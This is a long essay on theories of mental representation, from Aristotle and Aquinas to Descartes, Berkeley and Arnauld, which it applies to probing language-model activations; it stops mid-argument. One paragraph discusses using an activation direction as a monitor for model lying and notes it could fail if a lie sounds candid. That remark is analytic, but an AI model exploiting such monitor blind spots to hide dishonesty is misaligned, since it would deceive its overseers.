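# Whether representations must resemble or share in what they represent, and what this means for reading neural network states

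## The question and the terms it needs

A representation is something that stands for something else, as the word "horse" stands for horses and a portrait for its sitter. Philosophers have argued since Aristotle about what relation must hold between them. Some require likeness, some require that the symbol and the thing have something identical in common, and some deny that we know the world through inner symbols at all. For most of its history the argument concerned words, pictures and minds. It now also applies to artificial neural networks, because researchers describe their internal states as representations of places, dates, emotions or truth.

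A street map of Paris and the list of numbers that a language model computes when it processes the word "Paris" both seem to be about the city. Researchers call such a list an activation. The map seems to need little explanation. Its makers surveyed Paris, its lines match the layout of the streets, and people use it to find their way around. Because its origin, likeness and use all connect it to the same city, nobody has to decide which of them makes it a map of Paris.

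Someone does have to decide what an activation represents. It is a list of numbers that nobody drew and that looks like nothing in particular, and the model that produced it typically learned from text alone. Yet Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, found that a simple formula recovers a place's rough latitude and longitude from the activation for its name. In that respect, the activation seems a little like a map.

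### What an activation is

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns each token an initial list of numbers, called a vector. A stack of layers then updates every vector in turn, partly from the vectors of earlier tokens, so "Paris" after "Texas" can end up with different numbers from "Paris" after "France". An activation is one token's vector as it leaves one layer. Each activation has 8,192 entries in the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama-2, the largest model that Gurnee and Tegmark studied.

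Just as two numbers fix a point on a map, 8,192 numbers fix a point in a space of 8,192 dimensions. A direction in that space is also a list of 8,192 numbers, *w*. To find how far an activation *a* lies along *w*, one multiplies their matching entries and adds the products: a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₙwₙ. "This direction represents latitude" means, at a minimum, that the sum is larger for places further north.

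Researchers find such directions with a probe, a small model trained to predict some property from activations. Gurnee and Tegmark ran the names of 39,585 places through the models, saved the activation at the last token of each name, and fitted one direction for latitude and one for longitude. For places not used in the fitting, predictions from the largest model's activations accounted for about 91 per cent of the variation in the coordinates. They add that a probe's success does not imply that the model uses the information.

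Testing for use requires an intervention, in which the researcher edits the activations and observes what changes downstream. Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, gave models short texts of the form "Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol". They then replaced the activations at the first "Beth" with those at "Eve" from a parallel text in which Eve's mother is Daisy. The models answered as if Eve's mother were Alice and her daughter Carol. The replacement had transferred Eve's name but not her link to Daisy. A probe alone could not have shown how the rest of the network would use the transplanted state.

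### Vehicle, content and referent

In *How to think about mental content*, Egan separates a representation's vehicle, a physical state with causal powers, from its content. The map's vehicle is inked paper. The activation's vehicle is a state of computer hardware, which researchers describe with numbers. Content is what a vehicle presents, and it can be true or false of the world. If the city closed a street last year and the map still shows it as open, the content is out of date, though nothing about the paper is false. The referent is the thing, property or event that the representation stands for, in this case the city.

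A representation's content is distinct from its referent. "The capital of France" and "the host of the 1900 Olympics" both refer to Paris but present it differently, and a map of Atlantis has content but no referent. The literature uses these terms loosely. The encyclopedia article *Mental Representation* (Martínez, 2025) uses "content" for whatever a representation represents, which covers both. This causes few problems in cognitive science, but it matters more when a theory requires a symbol to share something with its referent, because sharing something with a city is much harder than sharing something with a description of one.

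For the activation, the vehicle is fairly easy to identify, although doing so involves choosing between one layer and several, or between the whole vector and a single direction in it. Its content and referent are much harder to settle. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a group of features in the model Mistral-7B that responds to "Paris" and "Chicago", but also to "France", "US" and "Europe". These responses are consistent with the group standing for places, for place names, or for the sort of sentence in which place names appear.

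### Four questions that run together

Martínez uses the term "representational status question" for the question of what makes a state a representation at all. Pebbles in a river represent nothing, and some activity in the brain's visual pathway probably represents something, but researchers disagree about many cases in between, such as chemical signalling in bacteria. Some also question how much of cognition needs representations. For example, a fielder could catch a ball by computing where it will land, or by running so that the ball appears to move at constant velocity, which uses no internal representation of the landing point.

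Answering the status question, whether a state is a representation, does not settle what fixes its content. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the frog, whose optic tectum (a visual area of the brain) responds to moving dark spots and drives the snap at prey. Biologists have known this for decades, but they still dispute what exactly the neural state represents. A theory of content has to leave room for misrepresentation, in which a vehicle presents something as so when it is not. The proposal that a state represents whatever causes it leaves no such room. Martínez gives the example of a red wall in ordinary light and a white wall under a hidden red bulb. If both produce the same state, the proposal gives it the content "red, or else white and lit in red", and the state can never be wrong.

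Whether a representation must resemble its referent depends on the kind of resemblance meant. In first-order resemblance the two share a property, as a red sample shares its colour with red paint. In structural resemblance the relations among the vehicles (the things that do the representing) match the relations among the referents, though the relations may differ in kind. In a thermometer, for example, "higher than" among mercury levels matches "hotter than" among temperatures. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, defines structural resemblance as a relation-preserving map, which is a way *f* of assigning a referent to each vehicle such that, whenever a relation R holds between vehicles *x* and *y*, a corresponding relation S holds between *f*(*x*) and *f*(*y*).

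The street map has both kinds of resemblance, since it uses distances on paper to represent distances on the ground. The activations for "Paris" and "Lyon" can at best have the structural kind, because we calculate their closeness from two lists of numbers, and it has nothing to do with how near the corresponding charges are to each other on a chip. So the old objection that nothing in the head or the machine is Paris-shaped does not count against structural resemblance. But Williams notes that structural matches are so common that a theory resting on them alone would make nearly everything a representation of nearly everything else. Most defenders therefore add that the system must exploit the match, in the sense that the match explains the system's success at some task. One can also object that representation doesn't require resemblance at all, since the word "Paris" represents the city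 without being like it in any way that matters.

Do we know the referent directly, or through its representation? When a traveller plans a walk in her hotel room, her map is an intermediary, something she knows first and from which she infers the streets. Some philosophers have thought that all perception works like this, with ideas in place of the map. Others reply that a person standing in the street sees the street directly. The existence of inner vehicles doesn't settle the question, because a vehicle can function without anyone inspecting it. In a language model, later layers compute with the activation for "Paris", but no part of the model looks at it as the traveller looks at her map.

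These questions are easily confused because a single theory often answers several of them at once, but the answers are separable. The Aristotelian doctrine of formal identity holds that the same form is present in the thing and in the knower, which can be a reason to deny that there is any intermediary between them. One can also hold that ideas resemble things and that we know only the ideas directly. Both views centre on a close relation between mind and thing, but they draw opposite conclusions about what we know first.

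### Four senses of "identical"

Several theories require more than likeness between a symbol and its referent. They require partial identity, which means that something in the symbol is the very same as something in the referent. Much then depends on what "the same" means.

In the strictest sense, sameness means being the same individual. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity Over Time* explains numerical identity as *a* and *b* being one thing and not two. A hot poker is still the same poker after it cools, but two copies of a street map are two things even if they match perfectly.

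The two copies are, however, the same in form or type. This is usually called qualitative identity, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's general entry on identity treats it as a matter of degree, so a poodle and a Great Dane have it to the extent that both are dogs. Philosophers have long disagreed about what this sameness is. Some hold that when two things are red, a single item, redness, is literally present in both, in which case first-order resemblance already amounts to partial identity. Others hold that there are only two red things that resemble each other, in which case "they share a form" just means that they are alike. Much of the disagreement between identity theories and resemblance theories is about this question, and no fact about brains or networks will settle it.

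Two systems can have the same structure even if their parts are not alike. A tune keeps its structure when a band plays it in a new key, although every note changes. But for the structure to be exactly the same, the elements of the two systems must pair off one to one, with none left over on either side, and every relation in one system must correspond to a relation in the other. Real maps fall well short of this because they leave out details such as lamp posts. In practice, "the same structure" means the same at some level of detail, which someone has to choose.

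Lastly, one thing may be a part of another. A tailor's swatch is a piece of the bolt of cloth it was cut from, and it also resembles the rest of the bolt. Overlap is a milder case, in which two things share a part, as neighbouring terraced houses share a party wall. This is the most literal form of partial identity. It is hard to see how any part of an activation could be a part of Paris. The idea is less odd where the referent is a piece of text, a number or another state of the same network.

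People can easily shift from one sense to another without noticing. They might start with "the model's states have the same structure as the map of Europe", move to "the model contains a map of Europe", and then conclude that something of Europe itself is in the model. There may be good evidence for the first claim and none for the last.

### Why "represents" needs a standard

Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside trained networks, and a large share of its findings take the form "this state represents that property". Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, lists earlier studies that used probes to argue that language models represent syntax, the position on an Othello board, truth and falsehood, and the beliefs of characters in stories. Some of these claims may come to matter in practice. Suppose a developer finds a direction that separates honest answers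 from dishonest ones and wants to monitor it for signs of lying. The monitor has some chance of working on new cases if the direction represents honesty, but if the direction instead tracks the vocabulary of candid-sounding sentences, the monitor will fail whenever a lie sounds candid. Accuracy on the examples used to find the direction might be the same either way.

The place probes show that the worry is real. Barenholtz repeated the analysis with static word vectors, which give each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words it tends to appear with, so no network processes the name. On the places that Gurnee and Tegmark had released, these vectors accounted for 50 to 59 per cent of the variation in the coordinates, compared with 88 to 91 per cent for Llama-2. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) estimates that, for places in the world and in the United States, the spelling of the names accounts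 for half to two-thirds of the raw score, but that the probes recover 63 to 77 per cent of what spelling does not explain. These results suggest that the activations carry information about location beyond the name, but that a high score alone is poor evidence of what they are about.

Baker and colleagues sort existing usage into three levels. At the loosest, a state represents whatever it carries information about, so a person's heart rate represents her excitement. A stricter level requires that the information be relevant to the system's goals or in a format the system could use, which researchers typically test with probes. The strictest requires that the system use the state, which normally takes an intervention to establish. They decline to rank the levels because they think each suits a different kind of research, which is reasonable for a survey of several fields. For the honesty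 monitor, however, only the strictest level seems sufficient, because the developer needs to know which state is shaping the answer.

The philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed a more demanding test in 2023. As *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) paraphrases it, an activation represents a property if it carries information about the property, the model uses that information, and the activation could misrepresent the property. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that the test ties every verdict to a particular task, which makes the verdicts less general and so less useful in explanation. It also objects to including the possibility of misrepresentation among the criteria.

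Researchers also disagree about how much to claim. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) defends the hypothesis that activations refer to objects in the world and have truth conditions. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) accept that engineers call any useful internal encoding a representation, but they argue that claims about models capturing reality itself need an account of what determines a representation's content, and that similarity between the states of different models does not supply one. Even if an activation for "Paris" carries the information, shapes the model's answers and is sometimes wrong, it could still be unclear whether it is about the city or about how people write about the city, since a model trained on text can often succeed at its task either way.

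## Aristotle to Ockham: knowing as taking on the form of the thing

The idea that a knower has something identical in common with the thing it knows goes back to Aristotle, who argued in *On the Soul* (*De anima*), in the fourth century BC, that to perceive or understand a thing is to take on its form. The claim appeals because it gives a definite answer to why a thought is about horses and not cows, which is that the thought has the form of a horse. Medieval philosophers writing in Arabic and Latin worked on it for centuries, and some of the best of them gave it up.

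### Form and matter

Aristotle separates a thing's matter, which in itself is not yet any particular thing, from its form, which makes it the thing it is. A lump of bronze has the potential to become a bell or a bowl, and the form of a bell makes it actually a bell. Form in this sense includes more than shape: heat is a form, which a kettle can have or lack, and humanity is the form of a human being.

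On this view, a thing changes by receiving a form. *Aquinas on Mental Representation* (Brower and Brower-Toland, 2008) gives the rule: a subject S comes to be F if and only if S receives the form of F-ness. A kettle becomes hot by receiving the form of heat and remains a kettle, but when a fertilised egg becomes human by receiving the form of humanity, a new thing comes to exist. Coming to know something is also a change, since a person who now sees red did not always see it. So the knower must also receive a form, and the obvious candidate is the form of the thing known.

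### Aristotle on sense and intellect

Aristotle compares the senses to wax, which takes the print of a signet ring without taking any of the ring's gold or iron. A sense similarly receives "the sensible forms of things without the matter". The eye responds to a thing's colour but not to its material. The comparison is easier to accept because Aristotle treats a quality such as colour as a ratio among the thing's ingredients, and the same ratio can hold in different materials.

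A sense organ also has to start out neutral. A hand feels water as warm or cold only if the water is warmer or colder than the hand, and Aristotle concludes that the sense is a kind of mean between opposites. Plants have no such mean. The sun warms a plant, but the plant feels nothing, because form and matter affect it together.

He then makes the stronger claim that when someone hears a bell, the bell's actual sounding and the person's actual hearing are one activity, although being a sound differs from being a hearing. This activity takes place in the hearer. When nobody is there to hear it, the bell keeps its power to sound, but the activity does not occur. The sounding and the hearing are strictly identical, as a single event under two descriptions, and this identity does not require any part of the bell to be in the hearer.

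Thinking raises harder problems, two of which Üçer (2018) reconstructs from Aristotle's *On the Soul* III.4 in *Özdeşlikten Temsile* ("From Identity to Representation"). In one, Aristotle holds that the intellect is simple, immaterial, able to think anything, and has nothing in common with anything. But if objects act on the intellect when it thinks, it must have something in common with them. He answers that the intellect is potentially all the things it can think, and actually none of them until it thinks, like a writing tablet with nothing yet on it.

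The other problem is whether the intellect can think about itself. If its own nature makes it thinkable, and everything thinkable is thinkable in the same way, then other thinkable things, such as stones, should have intellects too. If some added ingredient makes it thinkable, the intellect is no longer simple. Aristotle replies that in things without matter, the thinker and its object are the same. A stone has matter, so it is only potentially thinkable and has no intellect.

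Aristotle then makes the general claim that actual knowledge is the same as its object, and that the soul is in a way all existing things. He immediately qualifies this by adding that the soul contains the form of the stone, not the stone itself. *De la identidad formal a la semejanza en la caracterización del conocimiento* (Castello Dubra, 2021) traces how his vocabulary changes over the treatise. Likeness is prominent when he criticises earlier philosophers, and he still uses the term for sensation, but he replaces it with the language of identity when he reaches the intellect.

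Theories of this kind have trouble explaining error. Aristotle complains that philosophers who said "like knows like" could not explain it well, since they had to hold either that whatever seems is true or that error is contact with the unlike. His own view is that we are almost never wrong in seeing that there is white in front of us, but can easily be wrong about what the white thing is. Mistakes then arise when we combine forms, and hardly ever when we receive a single one. That seems right about many cases, but the white wall under a hidden red bulb is difficult, because there the error seems to be about the colour itself.

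### Avicenna changes his mind

Avicenna (Ibn Sina, c. 980–1037) accepted the identity of intellect and object in an early work, *al-Mabda' wa-al-ma'ad*. He later attacked it harshly in the psychology of his *Shifa* and in the *Isharat*, and blamed it on the Neoplatonist Porphyry. He asked what it could mean for one thing to become another. If the intellect and the form both exist afterwards, he argued, they are still two things. If only one exists, it has replaced the other, not united with it. In these later works, the intellect has an immaterial representation of the thing and does not become it.

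Üçer links the change to Avicenna's "flying man", a thought experiment about a person who hangs in the air with no sensations and is still aware of himself. Black explains that for Aristotle the intellect is a pure capacity, with nothing to reflect on until some object actualises it. If the self is aware of itself before it thinks of anything else, it is already something in its own right and can be the subject that has representations. There is then less reason to say that it turns into what it thinks. Avicenna kept using the word "union" in later writings, but Üçer argues that he meant only that a subject has representations.

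*The Union of the Knower and the Known* notes that the later philosopher Mulla Sadra defended the doctrine Avicenna had called impossible, and extended it to sensory perception. Avicenna's objection works well against numerical identity, but it does not obviously apply to the claim that a horse and a thought each have their own instance of one kind of form, which is roughly how many readers understand Aquinas.

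### Aquinas's account, step by step

Suppose a woman sees a horse in a field. According to Thomas Aquinas (c. 1225–1274), the horse's colour affects the air and then her eye, which takes on a sensible species ("species" is Latin for a form or likeness). The sensible species represents something particular because her eye is a bodily organ and a particular horse acts on it.

Her imagination, which Aquinas places in the brain, then has a phantasm, an image of this one horse that can remain after she stops seeing it. The phantasm is not enough for her to understand what a horse is, because it is a likeness of one individual, held in a bodily organ. The intellect, in Aquinas's view, has no organ and grasps the nature that all horses share. A material thing can produce a likeness in the senses, but it cannot produce an immaterial and universal one in the intellect.

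Aquinas therefore gives the intellect an active power, the agent intellect, which works on the phantasm by abstraction. Abstraction leaves out what belongs to this horse in particular, such as its size and place, and keeps the nature of a horse. The result is an intelligible species, which the receptive side of the intellect, the possible intellect, takes on as its own form. Brower and Brower-Toland say that an intelligible species is roughly what philosophers now call a concept, but Aquinas uses *conceptus* for something separate that the intellect produces when it uses the species to think, such as a definition of a horse.

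With so many items between the horse and the thought, we can ask which of them the woman knows. In his *Summa Theologiae*, Aquinas says that the intelligible species is that by which the intellect knows (*id quo*), rather than that which it knows (*id quod*). If we knew only our own species, he argues, we would lose our knowledge of external things, and we might have to accept that whatever seems true to anyone is true.

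Aquinas considers an objection based on Aristotle's doctrine that the intellect in act is the same as the thing it understands. If so, the thing must be in the intellect. But only the species of the horse is in the intellect, so the species must be what the intellect understands. Aquinas replies that the doctrine means only that the horse is in the intellect by its likeness. In the terms introduced earlier, the species is a vehicle and not an intermediary, because the woman knows the horse by means of the species and knows the species itself only if she reflects on her own thinking.

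### Why the soul is not a stone, and why stones know nothing

If a kettle that receives heat becomes hot, why doesn't an intellect that receives the form of a stone become a stone? Aquinas answers that a form can exist in two ways. In the stone it has natural being, and in the knower it has intentional being, the kind that makes something present to a mind. He has reason to draw some such distinction, because a person can become hot without thinking about heat and think about heat without becoming hot, but his answer mostly names the difference without explaining it.

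A further difficulty is that Aquinas classes intelligible species as qualities of the mind, whereas the form of a horse makes something a substance and is not a quality. Brower and Brower-Toland object that if a quality is not in itself the same as the form of a horse, it is hard to see how having it in a special way could make it the same. Koons (2019), in *Aristotle’s Formal Identity of Intellect and Object*, agrees that distinguishing two ways of having a form would not help. He proposes that the form of a horse belongs to a "node" inside an act of thought, a placeholder for an individual thing, and that only the act as a whole is a quality of the mind. The result is a thought and not an animal because something different receives the form.

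For Koons, the form in a thought and the form in a thing are the same if they are interchangeable. The form in the thought of a horse would make a real horse if it could inform a suitable body, and a real horse's form would serve as the concept if it could enter the thought. He admits that neither transfer is possible. So nobody could check the claim, and it is hard to say what supports it apart from the theory itself.

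The opposite worry is that two things can share a form without either knowing the other, as two stones do. The traditional reply is that a knower receives the form without its matter, and stones do not. This excludes stones and also Aristotle's plants, but air is harder to exclude. Aquinas holds that colour passes through the air to the eye without colouring the air. Air therefore receives the species of the colour much as the eye does, even though it cannot see.

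Aristotle noticed a version of this problem. He says that air takes on a smell, and that smelling must be something more, namely observing the result. Brower and Brower-Toland conclude that for Aquinas, receiving a species amounts to cognition only in something that is already a cognizer. John O'Callaghan, whom Koons quotes, says that a likeness in the intellect is a cognition because of the character of the recipient. They may be right about what Aquinas thought. But then the nature of the recipient explains why there is any knowledge at all, and the shared form explains at most what the knowledge is about.

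### Identity, likeness or neither

Two modern followers of Aquinas, Étienne Gilson and Norman Kretzmann, made strong claims for formal identity. Gilson wrote that the whole objectivity of human knowledge depends on it, and Kretzmann that it makes our access to the world "utterly direct". Pasnau, in *The Identity of Knower and Known*, argues that it can neither secure objectivity nor make our access direct. It does not answer a sceptic, who wants to know how we can tell that we are not dreaming, because a dreamer's ideas are not formally identical with anything outside. Anyone who assumes the identity from the start is assuming that things are as they seem.

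The formal identity of the species with the object also does not secure direct knowledge of the object. If the species is only a link in a causal chain, the identity makes no difference, because any theory of direct perception can allow such links. If we do apprehend the species, the defender has to say that in apprehending it we apprehend the object, because the two are identical. Pasnau doubts this inference even where there is only one thing, and he rejects it where the sameness is merely formal. He seems right, since someone who looks at one of two matching street maps has not thereby looked at the other. Pasnau does allow the doctrine a more modest use, to explain why a thought has the content it has.

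Commentators disagree about whether Aquinas even meant it to do that:

- Claude Panaccio reads formal identity as mere likeness, since Aquinas repeatedly appeals to likeness when he explains how a thing's nature can be in the mind. Eleonore Stump points out that Aquinas himself explains likeness as agreement in form, so it is unclear that the reduction gets anywhere.
- Pasnau, in a book of 1997 that Koons quotes, bases the identity on the uncontroversial fact that external things cause our impressions.
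- Brower and Brower-Toland think that all the standard readings share a mistake, the assumption that Aquinas wanted to analyse intentionality (a state's being about something) into sameness of form plus a special way of having it. On their reading he takes it as basic.
- Gyula Klima is more favourable to the doctrine. Koons credits him with impressive arguments that the problem of intentionality alone is enough to make formal identity worth taking seriously.

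Koons says the textual evidence that Aquinas treats intentionality as basic is inconclusive, and the texts do support different readings. Aquinas writes that a representation must *be* the species of the external object, but also that we should understand the joining of knower and known as a kind of representation and not as identity. If Brower and Brower-Toland are right, Aquinas describes in detail how concepts arise but doesn't explain why they are about anything. They accept this, and say that his account faces the usual challenges for theories that leave intentionality unexplained.

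### Two modern defences

In *Formal Identity as Isomorphism in Thomistic Philosophy of Mind*, Pimentel (2006) uses the mathematical idea of isomorphism to try to make the doctrine precise. He begins with encoding, a systematic transfer of information from a thing to a knower through causal processes. On his account, two forms are formally identical if and only if they are isomorphic, meaning they have exactly the same structure. His main case is the perception of individual objects. The account fits quite well with Aristotle's remark that a sensible quality is a ratio, because a ratio is a structure that can recur in a different material.

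The proposal makes formal identity much less mysterious, but it also brings it close to structural resemblance, and so faces the problem that structural matches are everywhere. Requiring encoding rules out accidental matches, but a gramophone record also encodes a performance through a causal process and preserves its structure, without hearing anything. Pimentel's account may therefore explain what sameness of form consists in, but the question about the stones still needs a separate answer.

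Koons's defence starts instead from the fact that we know some truths that could not have been otherwise, such as those of mathematics, though perception tells us only what is actually the case. Someone who had seen every swan might know that all were white and still not know whether a black one was possible. Koons calls this gap the "Veil of Contingency". It raises the question of how our judgements about what is possible or necessary can be reliable if nothing we perceive settles them.

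He pictures a thought experiment as building a model whose nodes stand for objects and have properties that correspond to real ones. If people who understand the relevant essences can build a model of a situation exactly when that situation is possible, they could learn that two properties are incompatible by trying to combine them and failing. In his first version of this account, the properties in the model are distinct counterparts of the real ones, so the mind has only a structural likeness of the world. But it would take a remarkable coincidence or a vast stock of mental properties for the counterparts to combine in just the cases where the originals do, and we would already need modal knowledge to pick the right counterparts.

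His second version replaces the counterparts with the very properties under investigation, which combine in the model as they do in the world because they are the same properties. This is probably the best argument that even exact likeness is not enough. Koons adds a case to show that true belief is not enough either. A drug gives people random intuitions, and one per cent of the people happen to get true ones. He says their true beliefs are not knowledge, because nothing connects those beliefs with the facts.

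David Lewis denied that our reliability about necessary truths needs explaining, because we cannot sensibly ask what we would have believed had they been false. Koons replies that we assess methods as well as single beliefs, and can ask why we ended up with a method that works. Evolution is a more serious rival to Koons's explanation. It helps to know that a bridge made of poor materials might fall, and Timothy Williamson has suggested that a grasp of possibility comes with such everyday knowledge. Koons answers that natural selection favours quick approximations, whereas a faculty that gives knowledge must be infallible in good conditions. He compares an engineer whose approximation is right 80 per cent of the time with one whose method is exact but who misapplies it a quarter of the time. Only the second, he says, ever *knows* the answer. A reader who thinks high reliability is enough for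 knowledge has much less reason to look beyond evolution.

The second version also seems unlikely to escape the problem that defeated the first. Koons holds that the form of a horse in a mind is numerically distinct from the form in any horse, so the mind has a further instance of the same kind. This helps only if it is an instance of the right form, so a thinker needs to have the essence of water in mind and not a rough stereotype of it. Koons thinks people wrongly imagine that water might not boil at 100 degrees at normal pressure because they confuse the two. He says that we grasp such essences only after a potentially long scientific investigation. That is plausible, but it means that we rely largely on ordinary inquiry to get the right form.

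### Olivi and Ockham do without species

The medieval critics of species had a simpler complaint, that the theory puts something between the mind and the world. Peter John Olivi (c. 1248–1298), a Franciscan, thought that knowing requires the mind to direct its attention to the thing itself. If a species had to represent the thing first, attention would stop at the species, which would veil the thing. He also denied that bodies can act on the soul, so on his view they could not stamp a species on it. On Castello Dubra's account, Olivi reverses the process, so that the act of knowing makes itself like the object.

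Aquinas's defenders can use his distinction to reply that the species is that by which we know, not something we attend to. The success of this reply depends on whether something can represent a horse to the intellect without the intellect noticing it, which Olivi thought impossible. People who are used to causal processes that run without an observer will probably find the idea less puzzling than he did.

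William of Ockham (c. 1287–1347) argued against species mainly on grounds of economy. When a horse is present, the horse and the intellect are enough to cause an act of knowing it. When the horse is absent, we can still think of it because earlier acts left a habit behind. Experience reveals no species in addition to these, so there is no need to suppose one. He also doubted that a likeness could be the original source of knowledge, since a statue of Hercules brings Hercules to mind only for someone who already knows what he looked like.

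Ockham nevertheless kept likeness for general concepts. At first he held that a concept is a *fictum*, an object that exists only in being thought and that resembles the things it stands for. He later identified the concept with the act of thinking, which he called a natural sign because the concept of a horse, unlike the word "horse", signifies horses without any convention. He could not appeal to a shared form, since he held that only individuals exist and that horses share no common nature. This left him with likeness alone, and it is hard to say in what respect an act of thinking is like a horse. Early modern philosophers faced much the same question about what they called ideas.

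## Descartes to the New Realists: the arguments against ideas as go-betweens

By the seventeenth century, physics had made it harder to believe that representations resemble what they represent. If paint is only a mass of tiny moving particles, it has no form of redness to send to the eye. Philosophers began using the word "idea" for whatever a mind has when it perceives or thinks of something, and many treated ideas as intermediaries between the mind and things like paint. Critics of this view disagreed widely, with one concluding that there are no material things and others that there are no ideas.

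### Descartes replaces likeness with correspondence

An object in front of the eye casts a small picture on the back of the eye. In *Optics* (1637), René Descartes follows this picture into the brain and grants that it still somewhat resembles the object. But he denies that we see by means of the resemblance, "as if there were yet other eyes within our brain" to look at the picture. He holds instead that the movements that make up the picture act on the soul, and that nature has arranged for each kind of movement to give the soul a certain sensation. The sensation need not resemble its cause. People struck in the eye see flashes in the dark, and when we see circles and squares, the pictures in our eyes usually contain ovals and rhombuses.

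Ben-Yami (2023), in *The Development of Descartes’ Idea of Representation by Correspondence*, argues that Descartes was the first to hold that a perception need only correspond to its object, and that he got the idea from his mathematics. Around 1619 Descartes designed an instrument for solving equations. Two arms share a hinge at *a*, and sliding rulers between the arms form a row of triangles that stay similar to one another however wide the hinge opens. The distances from the hinge to successive corners therefore grow in a constant ratio:

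ab : ac = ac : ad = ad : ae

If *ab* is 1 and *ac* is *x*, then *ad* is *x*² and *ae* is *x*³. To solve *x*³ = *x* + 2, one opens the hinge until *ae* is 2 longer than *ac* and then measures *ac*, which is about 1.52.

The ratios among the lengths match the ratios among the powers of *x*, even though a length is not a number. Descartes therefore gave up first-order resemblance between ideas and things but kept structural resemblance. The correspondence can also be coarse. Descartes reasons that if an object has ten thousand visible parts and only a thousand nerve fibres serve that area of the eye, the soul can tell apart at most a thousand colours, which is why a field of many-coloured flowers can look plain white from far away.

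At the start of *The World*, Descartes also remarks that words make us think of things they do not resemble. Readers often take this to be his model of perception, but Ben-Yami thinks it is only meant to show that an effect can be unlike its cause. The difference is important because the link between a word and its meaning is arbitrary, so "horse" could have meant cows. The lengths on the instrument are not arbitrary in this way, since nobody could swap them around and still solve the equation.

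### Locke's half-measure and Berkeley's principle

In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), John Locke argued that only some of our ideas resemble qualities in bodies. Our ideas of primary qualities, such as shape, size, motion and number, do. Our ideas of colour, taste, sound and warmth resemble nothing in bodies, which have only the power to produce such ideas in us. A snowball is as round as it looks, but nothing in it resembles our idea of white. Locke supports this with a bowl of water that feels cool to one hand and warm to the other. The water cannot be both, but the motion of its particles could have opposite effects on a hot hand and a cold one. He adds that shape never varies in this way, since nothing feels like a globe to one hand and a cube to the other.

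George Berkeley (1710), in *A Treatise Concerning the Principles of Human Knowledge*, answered that shape does vary, because the same object looks different from different positions. He conceded that such arguments prove only that our senses do not tell us which shape is the true one. His main objection is that Locke needs ideas to be like things that are not ideas, whereas "an idea can be like nothing but an idea". Suppose my idea of red is a copy of something outside my mind. If I can perceive the original, it is an idea too. If I cannot, I am claiming that a colour is like something invisible, which Berkeley thinks makes no sense. The same reasoning applies to shape and motion, so our ideas of Locke's primary qualities cannot be copies of things outside the mind either.

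Berkeley hardly argues for this principle in print, yet *Why Can An Idea Be Like Nothing But Another Idea?* notes that even opponents such as Thomas Reid and Mary Shepherd accepted it. In his private notebooks, he does argue that we can call two things alike only once we have compared them, and that the mind can compare only its own ideas, so nothing like an idea can exist in an unperceiving thing. The commentator Kenneth Winkler points out that this argument also needs the premise that things cannot be alike if it is impossible to find out that they are. That premise seems false, since two pebbles on a planet nobody could ever reach may still have the same shape.

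*Why Can An Idea Be Like Nothing But Another Idea?* finds a better argument in Berkeley's published views. To be alike is to share an intrinsic property, and the only intrinsic properties we can conceive are those of ideas. If an idea were like something other than an idea, it would need a property that we cannot conceive. But an idea has no such property, since there is nothing more to it than we are aware of.

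This argument is fairly convincing for first-order resemblance, but structural resemblance, as in Descartes's instrument, does not require a shared intrinsic property. Berkeley could reply that number is also "the creature of the mind", as he says elsewhere, so the instrument only connects one sort of idea with another. He would probably add that we cannot conceive of relations among unperceived things either. That may be so, but it is a separate claim that needs its own defence.

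Berkeley kept ideas but rejected matter. An apple, on his view, is a certain colour, taste, smell, shape and firmness that we have found together, and all of these are ideas. In the first edition of his book, he wrote that the object and the sensation are the same thing. This identity theory needs no go-between because it places the apple in the mind. Two centuries later, other philosophers also tried to do without a go-between, this time by locating the contents of the mind in the world.

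### Arnauld's quarrel with Malebranche

Nicolas Malebranche (1638–1715) held the most explicit version of the theory that ideas are intermediaries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Malebranche's Theory of Ideas and Vision in God* explains that he thought we see material things only through ideas that represent them, and that these ideas are in God. He argued that we need such ideas because the mind can immediately perceive only what is present to it. When we look at the stars, he reasoned, our soul does not leave the body to stroll about the heavens, so what we immediately see must be something present to the mind.

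Simon Foucher, an early critic, asked how immaterial ideas could represent material bodies that they do not resemble. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy also sets out a more awkward objection. If ideas are not states of our own minds, they are as external to us as everything else, so they are not present in the way Malebranche requires.

Antoine Arnauld (1612–1694) attacked the whole conception in *On True and False Ideas* (1683). He thought Malebranche had confused a thing's being nearby with its being present to the mind, which only means that one is perceiving or thinking of it. He also compared Malebranche's ideas to portraits. A portrait of Louis XIV makes people think of the king only if they already have some conception of him, as Ockham had said about the statue of Hercules. But according to Malebranche, we have no conception of the sun until we perceive the idea of it, so the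 idea could never make us think of the sun in the way a portrait makes us think of the king.

Arnauld proposed instead that an idea is simply an act of perceiving. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Antoine Arnauld* quotes him as accepting the near-truism that we know things through our perceptions of them, but insisting that we know them "without there being any intermediary between our perceptions and the object". This closely resembles Aquinas's distinction between what we know and what we know it by, and Arnauld cites Aquinas in the book. He also claimed that Descartes had meant the same. According to the encyclopedia entry, he makes a good case, though other readers, from Reid onwards, have found the claim puzzling.

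### Comparing ideas with things

Arnauld's proposal is easiest to assess against the three arguments that he and later critics used. Locke had already raised one of them as a problem for himself, when he asked how a mind that perceives nothing but its own ideas can know that they agree with things. H. A. Prichard pressed it again in *Kant's Theory of Knowledge* (1909). In full, it runs as follows:

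1. We know things outside us only through ideas that we take to be like them.
2. We are entitled to take an idea to be like a thing only if someone has compared the two.
3. To compare two things, a person must know each of them.
4. By premise 1, nobody knows the outside thing except through another idea, which raises the same problem.
5. So we are never entitled to take an idea to be like a thing, and we know nothing outside us.

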